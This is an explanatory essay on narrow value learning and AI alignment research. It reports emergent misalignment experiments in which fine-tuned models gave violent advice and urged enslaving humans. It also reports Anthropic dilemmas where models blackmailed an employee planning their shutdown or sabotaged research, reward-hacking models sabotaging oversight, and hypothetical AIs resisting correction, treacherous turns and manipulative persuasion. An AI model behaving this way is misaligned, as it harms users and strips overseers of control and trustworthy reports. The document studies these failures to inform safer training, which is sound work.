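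A reader of the toy model objected that it relies too much on people's answers to questions. People find it hard to use a consistent scale when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and they may not know they are doing it badly. The reader wanted a model of people that could learn about such errors from other evidence.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that the larger project behind the toy model has too many hand-designed parts, whereas progress in fields such as image recognition has come from large models with few of them. It also suggests that much of the difficulty probably lies in extracting the partial preferences. Finally, it objects to the meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them.

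The first objection has held up well, since language models now apply criteria such as "judgmental" without anyone designing the concept by hand. The third seems the most serious. Meta-preferences are supposed to settle conflicts between ordinary judgements, but people may be even less reliable about their meta-preferences than about those judgements.

A commenter on the essay proposed a simpler approach, similar to the one for the ambiguous face photos. The system would make up cases where plausible readings of a person's past answers imply different judgments, and ask her about them. The essay's author replied that people give contradictory answers about situations far from everyday life, and that two people who agree on all ordinary cases can still disagree about a utopia. The commenter's method would suit the birthday cards, because the owner can read any card the system makes up and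 say whether she likes it. It would work less well for questions where her answer depends on the wording.

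## What training on one narrow criterion does to other behaviour

Adding up scores for warmth, truthfulness and brevity assumes that a developer can train each quality without disturbing the rest. But a single set of weights produces everything a language model writes, so training it to write warmer cards may also change how it answers a question about the aunt's medicines. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported such an effect in 2026. Models trained to be warmer and more empathetic became sycophantic, meaning too ready to please the user, and made substantially more errors, as Liu, Bhatia and colleagues note in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026).

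The KL penalty gives limited protection here, because a developer who trains only on cards measures the policy's drift only on cards. The owner of the card program can ignore the problem, but a company that trains a general-purpose assistant can't, because, unlike her, it can't assume that nobody will ask about medicines.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

In the best-known case, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant's code contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the assistant never mentioned them. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck.

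According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the published paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some proposed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent advice. The researchers named this *emergent misalignment*.

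They also ran two controls, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One used the same requests but gave secure code in reply. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Since the second control contained the same insecure code, the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley's team suggested that the implied intention matters, because hiding flaws in code for someone who trusts you looks malicious, while supplying them to a teacher who asked for them doesn't.

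The model learned to reproduce example code, without any preference data from people comparing or scoring answers. The experiment therefore doesn't directly show what training on a learned reward would do.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that case. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, using a language model grader that rewarded insecure code, or incorrect advice on health, law or car maintenance. Significant misalignment appeared in many of these domains. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so the researchers inferred that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

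The same team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice. After the model was trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice, its suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Over-optimizing a flawed score on one task may therefore do harm outside that task.

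### Why one bad habit might bring others

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. They took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after training on bad advice, then found the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responded to text in which morally questionable characters speak. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

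The proposed explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, its first and longest stage of training. Training on harmful code then makes the model more likely to imitate characters who would write such code, and so to show their other habits too.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the model gives 99.9% of its weight to a careful assistant and 0.1% to a malicious one. The careful assistant hides flaws in code 1% of the time, and the malicious one does so 80% of the time. If training worked like updating on evidence, each example with a hidden flaw would multiply the odds of the malicious assistant by 80, and after two examples it would have 86% of the weight. If the user has asked for flawed code, both assistants supply it and the odds don't change, which matches the teaching control.

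Real training is slower and messier than this calculation, which also leaves out a third character, the careless programmer. Carelessness would explain the flawed code about as well as malice does, but it would not lead to advice about robbing banks. The persona account does not yet explain why the malicious character gains so much weight.

Researchers haven't settled on this account. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists two rivals, one based on the intention or context that the data imply and the other on properties of the training process. The evidence for each comes from different data, models and training methods, so nobody has yet been able to test them against each other.

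### How general the effect is

Domingues and colleagues also measured the effect under uniform conditions by training eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested each model for eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out questions from the training domain. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral-3-14B's score may partly reflect lost ability, because the model also got worse at ordinary tasks. Qwen3.8-27B's score may be low because the training method only partly reached its unusual architecture.

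A developer who relied only on Betley's eight main questions could also miss a change outside the behaviour being trained. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18.

It is also hard to tell whether a model has recovered. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1% with only 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found similarly rapid recoveries, but traced them largely to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could misalign and realign the same models repeatedly.

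Dubiński and colleagues found that some models only appear to have recovered. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when it was instructed to answer in a format that resembled code. Training on the teaching control data also caused more misalignment than it had seemed to. After this training, GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions resembled the training requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

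### Sixty-six values, trained one at a time

Most of these experiments trained models to behave badly. Liu and colleagues studied what happens when the trained quality is desirable. They began with the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave, which other researchers had split into 211 principles. Liu and colleagues kept the principles that a reader could judge from a single exchange and whose opposite a model could plausibly produce. After they removed duplicates, 66 values remained.

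Nearly all of these are local criteria, because the evidence is in the conversation. Some are also fairly simple, such as avoiding unnecessary padding, while others take more judgement, such as preferring reversible outcomes to irreversible ones.

The training data came from six public collections of paired answers. A language model judged which answer in each pair better followed a given value, and the researchers kept only the pairs with a clear verdict. This gave them enough data for 49 of the values to have 4,000 pairs each, with no pair used twice. They then used direct preference optimization to train a separate copy of each of four base models on each value. The base models were Olmo and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A second set of runs used 5,000 written examples per value instead of comparisons. In both sets of runs, the data reflect a language model's reading of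 each value, not people's.

To test the results, the researchers generated 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. In one, a gardener who has just seen a frost warning wants a yes or no about pruning some roses, but the advice online is contradictory. The assistant can answer confidently or admit that it isn't sure.

A language model scored how well each trained model's actions followed a value, from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged these scores over all the scenarios involving that value. Let $a$ be the average for value $v_2$ before training on value $v_1$, and $a'$ the average afterwards. The spillover from $v_1$ to $v_2$ is

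$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \geq a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model scores 0.6 for honest feedback. If training it to avoid padding raises that score to 0.7, the model has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score of 1, and the spillover is 0.25. If the score falls to 0.45, the model has lost a quarter of its original score, and the spillover is −0.25.

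Training raised the target value by between 0.26 and 0.42 on average, depending on the model and method, but it also changed other values. In the Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, training on preferences raised the target by an average of 0.33 and shifted the other values up or down by an average of 0.18, more than half as much. In the worst case, a value lost 79% of its original score.

These figures describe changes in priorities. Every scenario sets two values against each other, so a gain for one usually means a loss for another, and training is unlikely to raise all 66 values at once. The test would probably not detect a change that made a model better or worse in every respect.

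### Predicting the spillover

Liu and colleagues found almost no relation between how similar two values' descriptions were in meaning and how much training on one value helped the other. They measured similarity by converting each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Across pairs of values, the rank correlation between this similarity and the spillover was 0.05.

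Similarity inside the model predicted the spillover better. For each value, the researchers had the base model write some answers that followed the value and some that violated it. They averaged the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) for each group and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a direction inside the network that roughly represents acting on that value. When two values had similar directions, training on one tended to raise the other. The best activation-based methods reached a correlation of 0.45.

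A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Liu and colleagues estimate that even a perfect measure of this kind could reach only about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions and spillover isn't. The method can suggest which side effects to check first, but it can't replace checking them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for harmful training, where a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

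The pattern of spillovers was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.76. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that different models represent values in a shared way. The full table of results suggests that the similarity also comes partly from how the models were trained. Two different models trained by the same method had correlations of 0.87 to 0.94, whereas comparisons between the two methods gave only 0.58 to 0.69. All the models also received the same preference pairs for a given value, so they may have learned the same incidental features of those pairs. For example, if the answers that avoid padding also happen to be blunter, every model will learn some bluntness.

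Liu and colleagues also applied the internal measure to values trained together, using models trained on 64 different sets of six values. They inserted a contrary answer into the conversation and tested whether each model kept to its values. Models trained on sets with more similar internal directions did so better (correlation 0.43), while similarity between the values' descriptions showed no significant relationship. A developer who combines several criteria could use the internal measure to identify sets that a model is likely to abandon when the conversation contains a contrary answer.

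### The right action, with and without reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports a case at Anthropic in which good behaviour in one situation mostly didn't spread to others, although emergent misalignment might lead us to expect it to spread as easily as bad behaviour. Earlier research had placed AI models in fictional dilemmas where misconduct would serve their goals. In one, an assistant with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed him.

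To reduce misconduct, the team first had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. The average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and respect established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still made the right choice in every transcript, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons instead of just ignoring the opportunity. Training on the best of these datasets reduced misconduct to about 3%.

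The most efficient dataset consisted of conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faced an ethical problem and the assistant gave thoughtful advice.

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size of dataset | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 22% |
| Right choices in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Right choices with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
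| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical problems | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice conversations therefore matched a dataset 28 times larger, and they did better on a broader automated test of misbehaviour. The broader test matters because training on near-copies of a test can improve the score on that test without changing much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on synthetic dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

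Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. The evidence fits this but doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The added instruction also told the assistant to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, so it may have changed more than the explanations. For the advice conversations, the most important step was the last, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without it, misconduct was 19%, even though the answers still gave advice about ethical problems. It is safer to conclude that two datasets can show the same correct choice and have very different effects.

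### Describing the values before training the behaviour

If reasons help, a developer could supply them in advance. *Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. A model's specification is the developer's written account of how it should behave, and in specification midtraining the model is trained on documents about the values in that account. According to Liu and colleagues, Chloe Li and colleagues used documents that describe a model following its specification, so that later training on a single principle would generalise to the rest. Desiree Cho and colleagues did something similar with documents that describe the desired principles.

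The idea is that later examples are ambiguous and the documents can influence how a model interprets them. A model trained on documents about an assistant who is brief out of respect for the reader's time may learn something different when it is later trained on short answers than a model that never saw those documents.

Kutasov and colleagues tried a similar method with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

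Two related projects also studied this influence. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) covers an earlier stage of training and cites evidence that models tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the risk that models trained on many accounts of misaligned AI will come to behave that way.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested training on documents about one value, compassion for animals, which few developers train for. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 77% on their 26-question test after training on about 3,000 documents, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers. Training on the documents also made the model more compassionate towards humans, though the documents weren't about them. The comparison of scores favoured the documents, however, because they contained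 about 5.1 million tokens of relevant text, against 0.2 million in the questions and answers.

The advantage also disappeared after training on 5,000 ordinary, unrelated examples. This conflicts with Anthropic's result, but the two tests differed in several ways. Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour, which supported the values in the documents, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh's had nothing to do with animals. A value may need some support from later training to survive that training.

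### Inferring broad values from narrow training

The effects of narrow training spread much further in some experiments than in others. Training on bad code led to bad advice on unrelated subjects, but training on thousands of correct choices barely improved behaviour in very similar dilemmas. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including in domains they hadn't used for training. So the difference between the first two results can't be because only bad behaviour spreads.

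One way to reconcile these findings is that a model generalises from what its examples imply about the character who would produce them. Training on the same insecure code had very different effects depending on whether the user had asked for it, and training on the same refusal to commit blackmail had different effects depending on the reasoning around it. A refusal without reasoning fits many characters, including one who didn't notice the opportunity. This is still a conjecture, and it can't fully explain the findings if something as superficial as answer length can also change the outcome.

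In either case, a high score on one criterion is weak evidence about a system's other values. The wording of the criterion doesn't help much in predicting them either, given the correlation of 0.05, so a developer has to test other behaviour directly. Those tests should include questions that resemble the training data, because Dubiński and colleagues found that such questions exposed problems that didn't show up with ordinary ones.

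This is a particular difficulty when learning from simple comparisons, because they don't include reasons. When the owner picks the warmer of two birthday cards for an aunt, her choice fits both a writer who cares about the aunt and one who flatters everybody. Both would write good cards, but only the first would tell the aunt something she doesn't want to hear about her medicines. More comparisons between cards may never distinguish the two writers. The owner could add a sentence explaining her choice, or include cases in which kindness and flattery lead to different answers.

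## Reasons to start with narrow cases, and the objections

Supporters give two reasons for people who worry about very capable AI to start with narrow problems, even though a criterion as simple as warmth can have unexpected side effects. The first is that narrow value learning might achieve much of what people hope for from ambitious value learning. The second is that it might be good practice, because researchers can check whether they have succeeded and their failures do little harm. These reasons need different evidence, since a method could be excellent practice and still be no use for controlling a powerful system.

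### Christiano's defence of the narrow approach

In his essay on Arbital, Christiano admitted it was unclear whether anything short of the ambitious project could solve the problem that ultimately matters. He still thought safety researchers had dismissed the narrow project too quickly.

His first argument is that people have some clear instrumental goals even when their final goals are unclear. They want to stay in control of the AI systems they use, gain resources, and better understand the world and their own wishes. A system that pursued these goals with all its ingenuity would be at no great disadvantage against less careful competitors, and whatever it gained would stay under its user's control. Nobody would have to settle hard ethical questions first, just as the owner of the card program can want an off switch without having a theory of the good life.

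Control is much harder to judge than warmth. A person may approve every decision a system makes only because its reports never give her a reason to object. Nobody could tell this from any single decision, so control is not a local criterion. Christiano accepted that the system would need a robust concept of "meaningful control", but pointed out that the concept wouldn't have to cover situations radically unlike the training examples, because the system could keep asking its users as conditions changed. This works if conditions change gradually and the users can still give useful answers. It helps much less if an early mistake leaves them unable to correct later ones.

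A reader raised a related worry with Shah, that a system may be unable to decide which resources matter in a new situation if it doesn't know what resources are for. Shah replied that the system could have a rough idea of people's final goals, for example that they don't want to die and probably prefer happiness to suffering, without being able to turn that idea into a function to maximise. A good human assistant works in much the same way.

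However, learning methods don't reliably distinguish means from ends. Someone comparing clips of a cooking robot may prefer the one in which it has reached the fridge, because that is a step toward making dinner. A reward model fitted to this choice may learn to reward standing by the fridge.

Christiano's second argument is that a system could help a person think about her values without knowing what they are. Many mistakes people make while deliberating, such as forgetting an argument they had accepted, go against what they are trying to do at that moment, so a narrow learner could correct them. With enough time, advisers and automated tools, the improved deliberation could then supply a definition of value, under which an outcome is good to the extent that the person would judge it good after thinking about it at length.

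This depends on agreement about what counts as a mistake. Forgetting an argument is clearly a mistake, but if an eloquent adviser talks someone out of her religion, people will disagree about whether she has made an error or corrected one. *New year, new research agenda post* (2022), which argues for solving value learning in full first, makes a similar point about manipulation. Calling something manipulation means rejecting some of the preferences that people's behaviour reveals, so a system can't avoid manipulating people without knowing which of their preferences they would want it to disregard.

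The third argument is that help with short-term goals may be all people need. They could form and carry out very sophisticated plans with good assistants that each help only with the next step. But a person who approves each step may still dislike the eventual result.

He expected that effective narrow value learning would make it much simpler to control even superintelligent systems, though he said that researchers didn't yet understand the connection well. His arguments aren't specifically about simple, local criteria, so they support work on warmth or backflips only if methods that succeed there also help with harder concepts such as control.

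### Which narrow problems matter in the long run

Shah also thought that only some narrow research would help with this. Much of it improves performance in one domain by building in knowledge of that domain, or assumes that somebody has already listed the features that matter. He doubted that such work would be relevant to much more powerful systems, and picked out several problems that would be:

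- What should a system assume about the person giving feedback, and can it manage with weaker assumptions?
- How can people learn to give better feedback?
- What should a system do when different kinds of evidence conflict, such as what a person says and what she does?
- How can a learned reward keep working in a new environment?

OpenAI's work on summaries showed that the second problem matters a good deal. Shah was most excited about the third, because a system could show people the conflict and accept their answer. He didn't expect that to work for a superintelligent system, since some contradictions in human preferences may be too hard for people to resolve correctly. He was less hopeful about the fourth. Learned reward functions generally don't extrapolate well, even though a reward function seems as if it should take less information to describe than the behaviour it produces, and so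 be easier to learn.

His larger hope was that narrow value learning would produce *corrigibility*, a willingness to accept correction from people. A system that learned what its overseer currently wants and acted on it should let her correct it, because she wants to be able to. But Shah was slightly more optimistic about training corrigibility directly, for example by having a system imitate a corrigible person, than about getting it as a by-product of narrow value learning.

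He said it was far too early to be confident about this. The later experiments on spillover between values give his preference some support, because the effects of training on one value were hard to predict from a description of it. A developer who wants corrigibility should probably train and test for it explicitly.

### Practising while failures are cheap

Narrow cases can be useful for research even if the methods developed on them can't control powerful systems. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed that researchers practise on models that already contain more knowledge of a particular subject than some people have. Her example was GPT-3, a language model from 2020 whose training text included a vast amount about illness. It could probably have given better medical advice than strangers on Reddit, but it was trained to continue text, so it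 often wrote what a random internet user might say. Researchers would have to get the best advice out of the model, and tell whether they had succeeded, even though the people training it had less medical knowledge than it contained.

Cotra suggested an experiment called *sandwiching*, in which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less able group trains the model without help from the experts. For example, people who can't program might train a model to write code, or people who know only one language might train a translator. Someone then compares the result with a model that the experts trained. Everyone may be in the less able group's position with more advanced systems, but in this experiment someone can check whether the group was right.

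Cotra expected several benefits. Researchers would learn practical skills, such as choosing and training judges and combining their verdicts. People would have more trustworthy assistants by the time more dangerous systems arrived. Serious problems such as deception, if they arose, would appear first in models too weak to cause a catastrophe, while researchers still had time to study them.

One objection is that the worst problem, a *treacherous turn*, may not appear in weak models. In a treacherous turn, a system behaves well during training because it understands that it is in training, then causes harm once it no longer needs to behave well. Cotra agreed that her projects weren't designed to find this. She thought milder forms would probably come first, and that most other practical research didn't address the problem either.

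Others worried that the work would amount to product development, or that impressive demonstrations would attract more investment in AI. Cotra replied that a company would choose the easiest tasks and the best judges, whereas sandwiching deliberately uses worse judges. She also estimated that the world was spending about 100 times as much on AI as on this kind of alignment work. A dollar spent on the work would have to attract about $100 of new investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as the alignment work. She thought this unlikely, though the worry reduced her enthusiasm somewhat.

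Cotra's argument supports narrow *domains* but partly counts against simple *criteria*. She wanted tasks on which people struggle to recognise good work, but the owner of the card program can easily tell which draft is warmer. Cotra was also less excited about training models never to do some particular bad thing, as Redwood Research's project on injury-free stories tried to do. Such projects don't usually teach anyone how to supervise work that is hard to judge, and companies already have good reasons to make their products reliable. She still wanted more of both kinds of research.

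A simple criterion can still be useful for her purpose if the experimenter makes it harder to judge. A commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* suggested giving people who could do a task too little time, or withholding relevant facts from them. With the birthday cards, an experimenter could hide from a judge that the aunt has given up her garden, ask the judge to find the unkind card with a model's help, and then reveal the answer.

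### The first sandwiching experiment

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment at Anthropic that tested a simplified version of Cotra's proposal. *Scalable oversight* means supervising AI in ways that keep working when the AI is better than its supervisors at the task. Participants talked however they liked with a 52-billion-parameter model that was often wrong, and then answered multiple-choice questions. They didn't train the model.

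Some questions came from specialist exams. Others were about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult, so they needed help with what would otherwise have been ordinary reading.

| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model alone, with the best method tested | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
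| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The participants found ways to get reliable information from an unreliable model. On exam questions, they learned to trust the model's facts more than its long chains of reasoning. They also asked about each answer in a separate conversation, which exposed inconsistencies. On story questions, they asked the model for a quotation from the text and checked it.

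The participants also became too confident. When the group's combined confidence in an exam answer was 99%, the highest the scoring allowed, the answer was right only 81% of the time. Some believed false claims because the model made them sound plausible. With real scalable oversight, nobody could point out these errors.

The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and five people per task. Bowman and colleagues dropped one person from each group who did far better than the others without help, because a sandwiching experiment needs participants who know less than the model. Dropping them may have hidden cases in which the model was no help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. People supervising a system that knows more than anyone would not have this feedback. Accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average from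 the first half of the assisted questions to the second, which suggests that the feedback made little difference to the scores.

According to *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers have since used sandwiching to assess methods such as *weak-to-strong generalization*, which trains a larger model on a smaller model's imperfect labels. But *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that if a system trained by such a method seems to misbehave when no experts are available, its overseer can't easily tell whether the system is wrong or she is.

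Another commenter on Cotra's proposal doubted that sandwiching would get far, because people have faced the same problem for centuries. For example, a business owner relies on a lawyer who doesn't fully know what she wants from a contract, and she would usually end up with a better one if she were also a legal expert. The commenter expected systems trained on human feedback to produce work that looks good to supervisors without being good. A third commenter noted that people mostly agree on how to judge medical advice, so an experiment on it avoids the ethical disagreements that would arise elsewhere. This seems right, and it also applies to experiments on warmth and backflips. These experiments can show whether people can teach a system a standard they already share, but they don't help people choose the standard.

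### Telling preferences from mistakes

A more basic objection is that behaviour alone can't reveal what anybody wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* $p$, which represents how she turns wants into actions, including all her biases. Together they produce her policy:

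$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose a system knows $\pi$ completely, so that it can predict everything she will ever do. It still has to work out $p$ and $R$, and many pairs fit. Imagine that the owner of the card program always picks the warmer draft:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Warm cards | She picks the draft she likes more |
| Cold cards | She picks the draft she likes less |
| Nothing at all | She picks the warmer draft whatever she wants |
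| To make exactly the choices she makes | She does what she wants at each moment |

More observations can't help, because every row predicts the same choices. In general, any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. So if a system makes no assumptions about the planner, then whatever it does, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

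Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't choose between these pairs by preferring the simplest, as scientists often do with theories that fit equally well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Turning the first row into the second only requires reversing both the reward and the planner, which takes very little extra code. The last two rows need little more than a description of the behaviour.

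A reasonable account of a person would probably be longer, because it would have to specify her mistakes in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. (The claim that reasonable accounts are longer is a conjecture, and the results as a whole assume a reasonable choice of programming language.)

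The solution is to add *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which rewards are likely. People must share some of these, since they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. The paper calls its result "no reason for despair", because a few such assumptions might be enough for a system to infer the rest from data.

The theorem still applies to narrow tasks, but they make the assumption much easier to defend. In the Bradley–Terry model, developers assume that $\beta$, the multiplier for how reliably the rater picks the better card, is positive, meaning that she tries to pick the better card and usually succeeds. She would pick card A over card B 88% of the time if $\beta = 1$ and A scored 2 points higher, but also if $\beta = -1$ and A scored 2 points lower. With a question as plain as "which of these is warmer?", anyone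 can check the assumption about $\beta$ by reading the two cards.

The assumption becomes less safe when the task is harder to judge. The labels from OpenAI's first summary project were consistent with labelers either liking copied text or taking a shortcut. The researchers could call it a shortcut only because they had their own view of what a good summary was. If the question is what makes a good life, it is much less clear whose view we should use to decide which choices are mistakes.

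Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases along with their preferences. Shah discussed this on AXRP (2020), a podcast about AI safety research, using the example of people who discount the future more heavily than could be rational. But Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that without a limit on the kinds of error people might make, we still can't be sure that the system has learned the right biases.

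*New year, new research agenda post* concludes that researchers should learn to model people properly before building superintelligent AI. A system that assumes people can't be manipulated will interpret successful deception as evidence that people love being deceived. A smoker's behaviour shows that he wants cigarettes, but he may want a system to treat that desire as an addiction. Developers could fix such problems one at a time, but the post argues that solving value learning would eventually be quicker.

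That is a good criticism of shortcuts, but the alternative is much less developed. The post says that nobody could design a satisfactory value learner even with unlimited computing power, and its own sketch of one depends on unsolved steps that it calls "miracles". For a card program, it makes more sense to state the simple assumption and check it.

### Why a narrow goal can lead to resistance

A capable system that simply maximises its current estimate of a preference can cause trouble even if it has learned that preference correctly. Suppose a household robot has learned that its owner likes clear tables. It predicts that tomorrow she will tell it to leave her half-finished jigsaw alone. By its current estimate, a year of clearing every table scores 100 points, and a year of working around the jigsaw scores 70. If it can stop her from correcting it, its highest-scoring plan is to do so.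 It has a motive to keep itself running and to acquire resources for the same reason.

A system that has learned only narrow preferences also has a particular need for correction, because people's subgoals change.

Developers could give a large negative score to interfering with feedback, or give the system a model of the world in which its actions don't affect the feedback. Shah thought something along these lines was promising. Developers could also keep the system uncertain about the reward, so that feedback can improve its expected result. This helps, but the benefit of feedback disappears as the system becomes more confident. If the sandwich drone had been 99.9% sure where its owner wanted lunch, instead of 70%, the text message could have improved the expected result by only about 0.001, and the drone wouldn't have waited.

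Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rationality doesn't require an advanced system to maximise anything across all situations, and that developers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent only within a limited area. This leaves open whether such systems would stay competitive with ones that do maximise.

A program that only writes cards can't prevent its owner from retraining it, so the objection doesn't apply to it. The objection applies to systems that can plan ahead and affect the people who correct them, however simple their criterion is. Experiments on programs like the card writer therefore provide little evidence about resistance to correction.

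### When a familiar criterion meets a powerful system

One proposal for keeping a powerful AI safe is to let it act only in ways that ordinary people would recognise as normal and good, and otherwise do nothing. Stuart Armstrong describes a flaw in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*. He imagines an AI that makes a video to persuade someone to do something reasonable. The video looks ordinary, but the AI has chosen a colour scheme that happens to hypnotise this viewer. The video and what the viewer does both look normal, but the way the video persuades the viewer is wrong. "Looks normal to a person" was a good criterion for human behaviour because people can't manipulate each other this way.

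A commenter replied that Armstrong had in mind an AI trained to get good grades from people, which might well learn to *appear* helpful. An AI could instead learn the concept of following norms and apply it to its whole plan, as the AI itself understands that plan. It would then count the hypnotic colours against the video, because it would know what they were for. This is a real improvement if it works, but the AI must have learned the intended concept, and people would find it hard to check whether it had.

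Armstrong also considered an AI that asks people what they prefer. Asking "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually a waste of time, but the question matters a great deal if a cat is between the robot and the wall. The AI already has to know a lot about what people care about to tell which questions are worth asking. Another commenter objected that a well-meaning person could help an alien without first knowing its values, by being careful and learning how it thinks. Armstrong doubted this, at least for a sufficiently strange alien. The disagreement matters less for current language models and people, because the models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

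*What Values May an AI Learn?*, a LessWrong essay from January 2026, gives a reason to expect an AI to learn the wrong concept. It imagines a chatbot with a *critic*, a component that learns to predict how much reward a person will give each answer. The developers want the critic to value honesty, but "say what the user believes is true" is about as simple a rule. Suppose the person rewards whatever she believes, and she is mistaken in 5 cases out of 100, where the two rules recommend different answers. The honest rule then predicts the reward correctly 95 times and the other rule 100 times, so training favours the other rule.

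Simple, local criteria reduce this problem, because the judge is seldom mistaken about them. If she is never mistaken, both rules predict the reward equally well, so the data favours neither the honest rule nor the dishonest one. The rules start to differ only when the system meets questions the judge can't answer, and by then it may be powerful enough for the difference to be dangerous. The essay calls this change the "distributional leap" and notes that nobody can safely test a system after it.

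The essay says that its chatbot doesn't work like current language models, which start from human reasoning. It says this starting point probably helps explain why those models are mostly nice, but expresses less confidence that the effect will last as developers use more reinforcement learning. The argument is therefore a reason not to infer too much from good results on familiar cases, but it doesn't show that current methods will fail. Researchers can study part of the problem now by including cases where the experimenter knows the judge is wrong, as in sandwiching.

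### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea, behind the arguments so far, that learning narrow preferences could be a step towards something larger. They doubt that a reward function can capture even one person's values, because people may have no common scale on which to compare, say, a friendship and a career. They therefore think that reward learning suits only narrow tasks and situations in which people are willing to put their values on one scale, and that collecting more preferences would not help elsewhere.

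One proposal is to align each system with the standards appropriate to its role. A system with a limited job would meet criteria specific to that job, and a general assistant would meet the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. The result would be many systems with different standards, instead of one system that serves the combined preferences of humanity.

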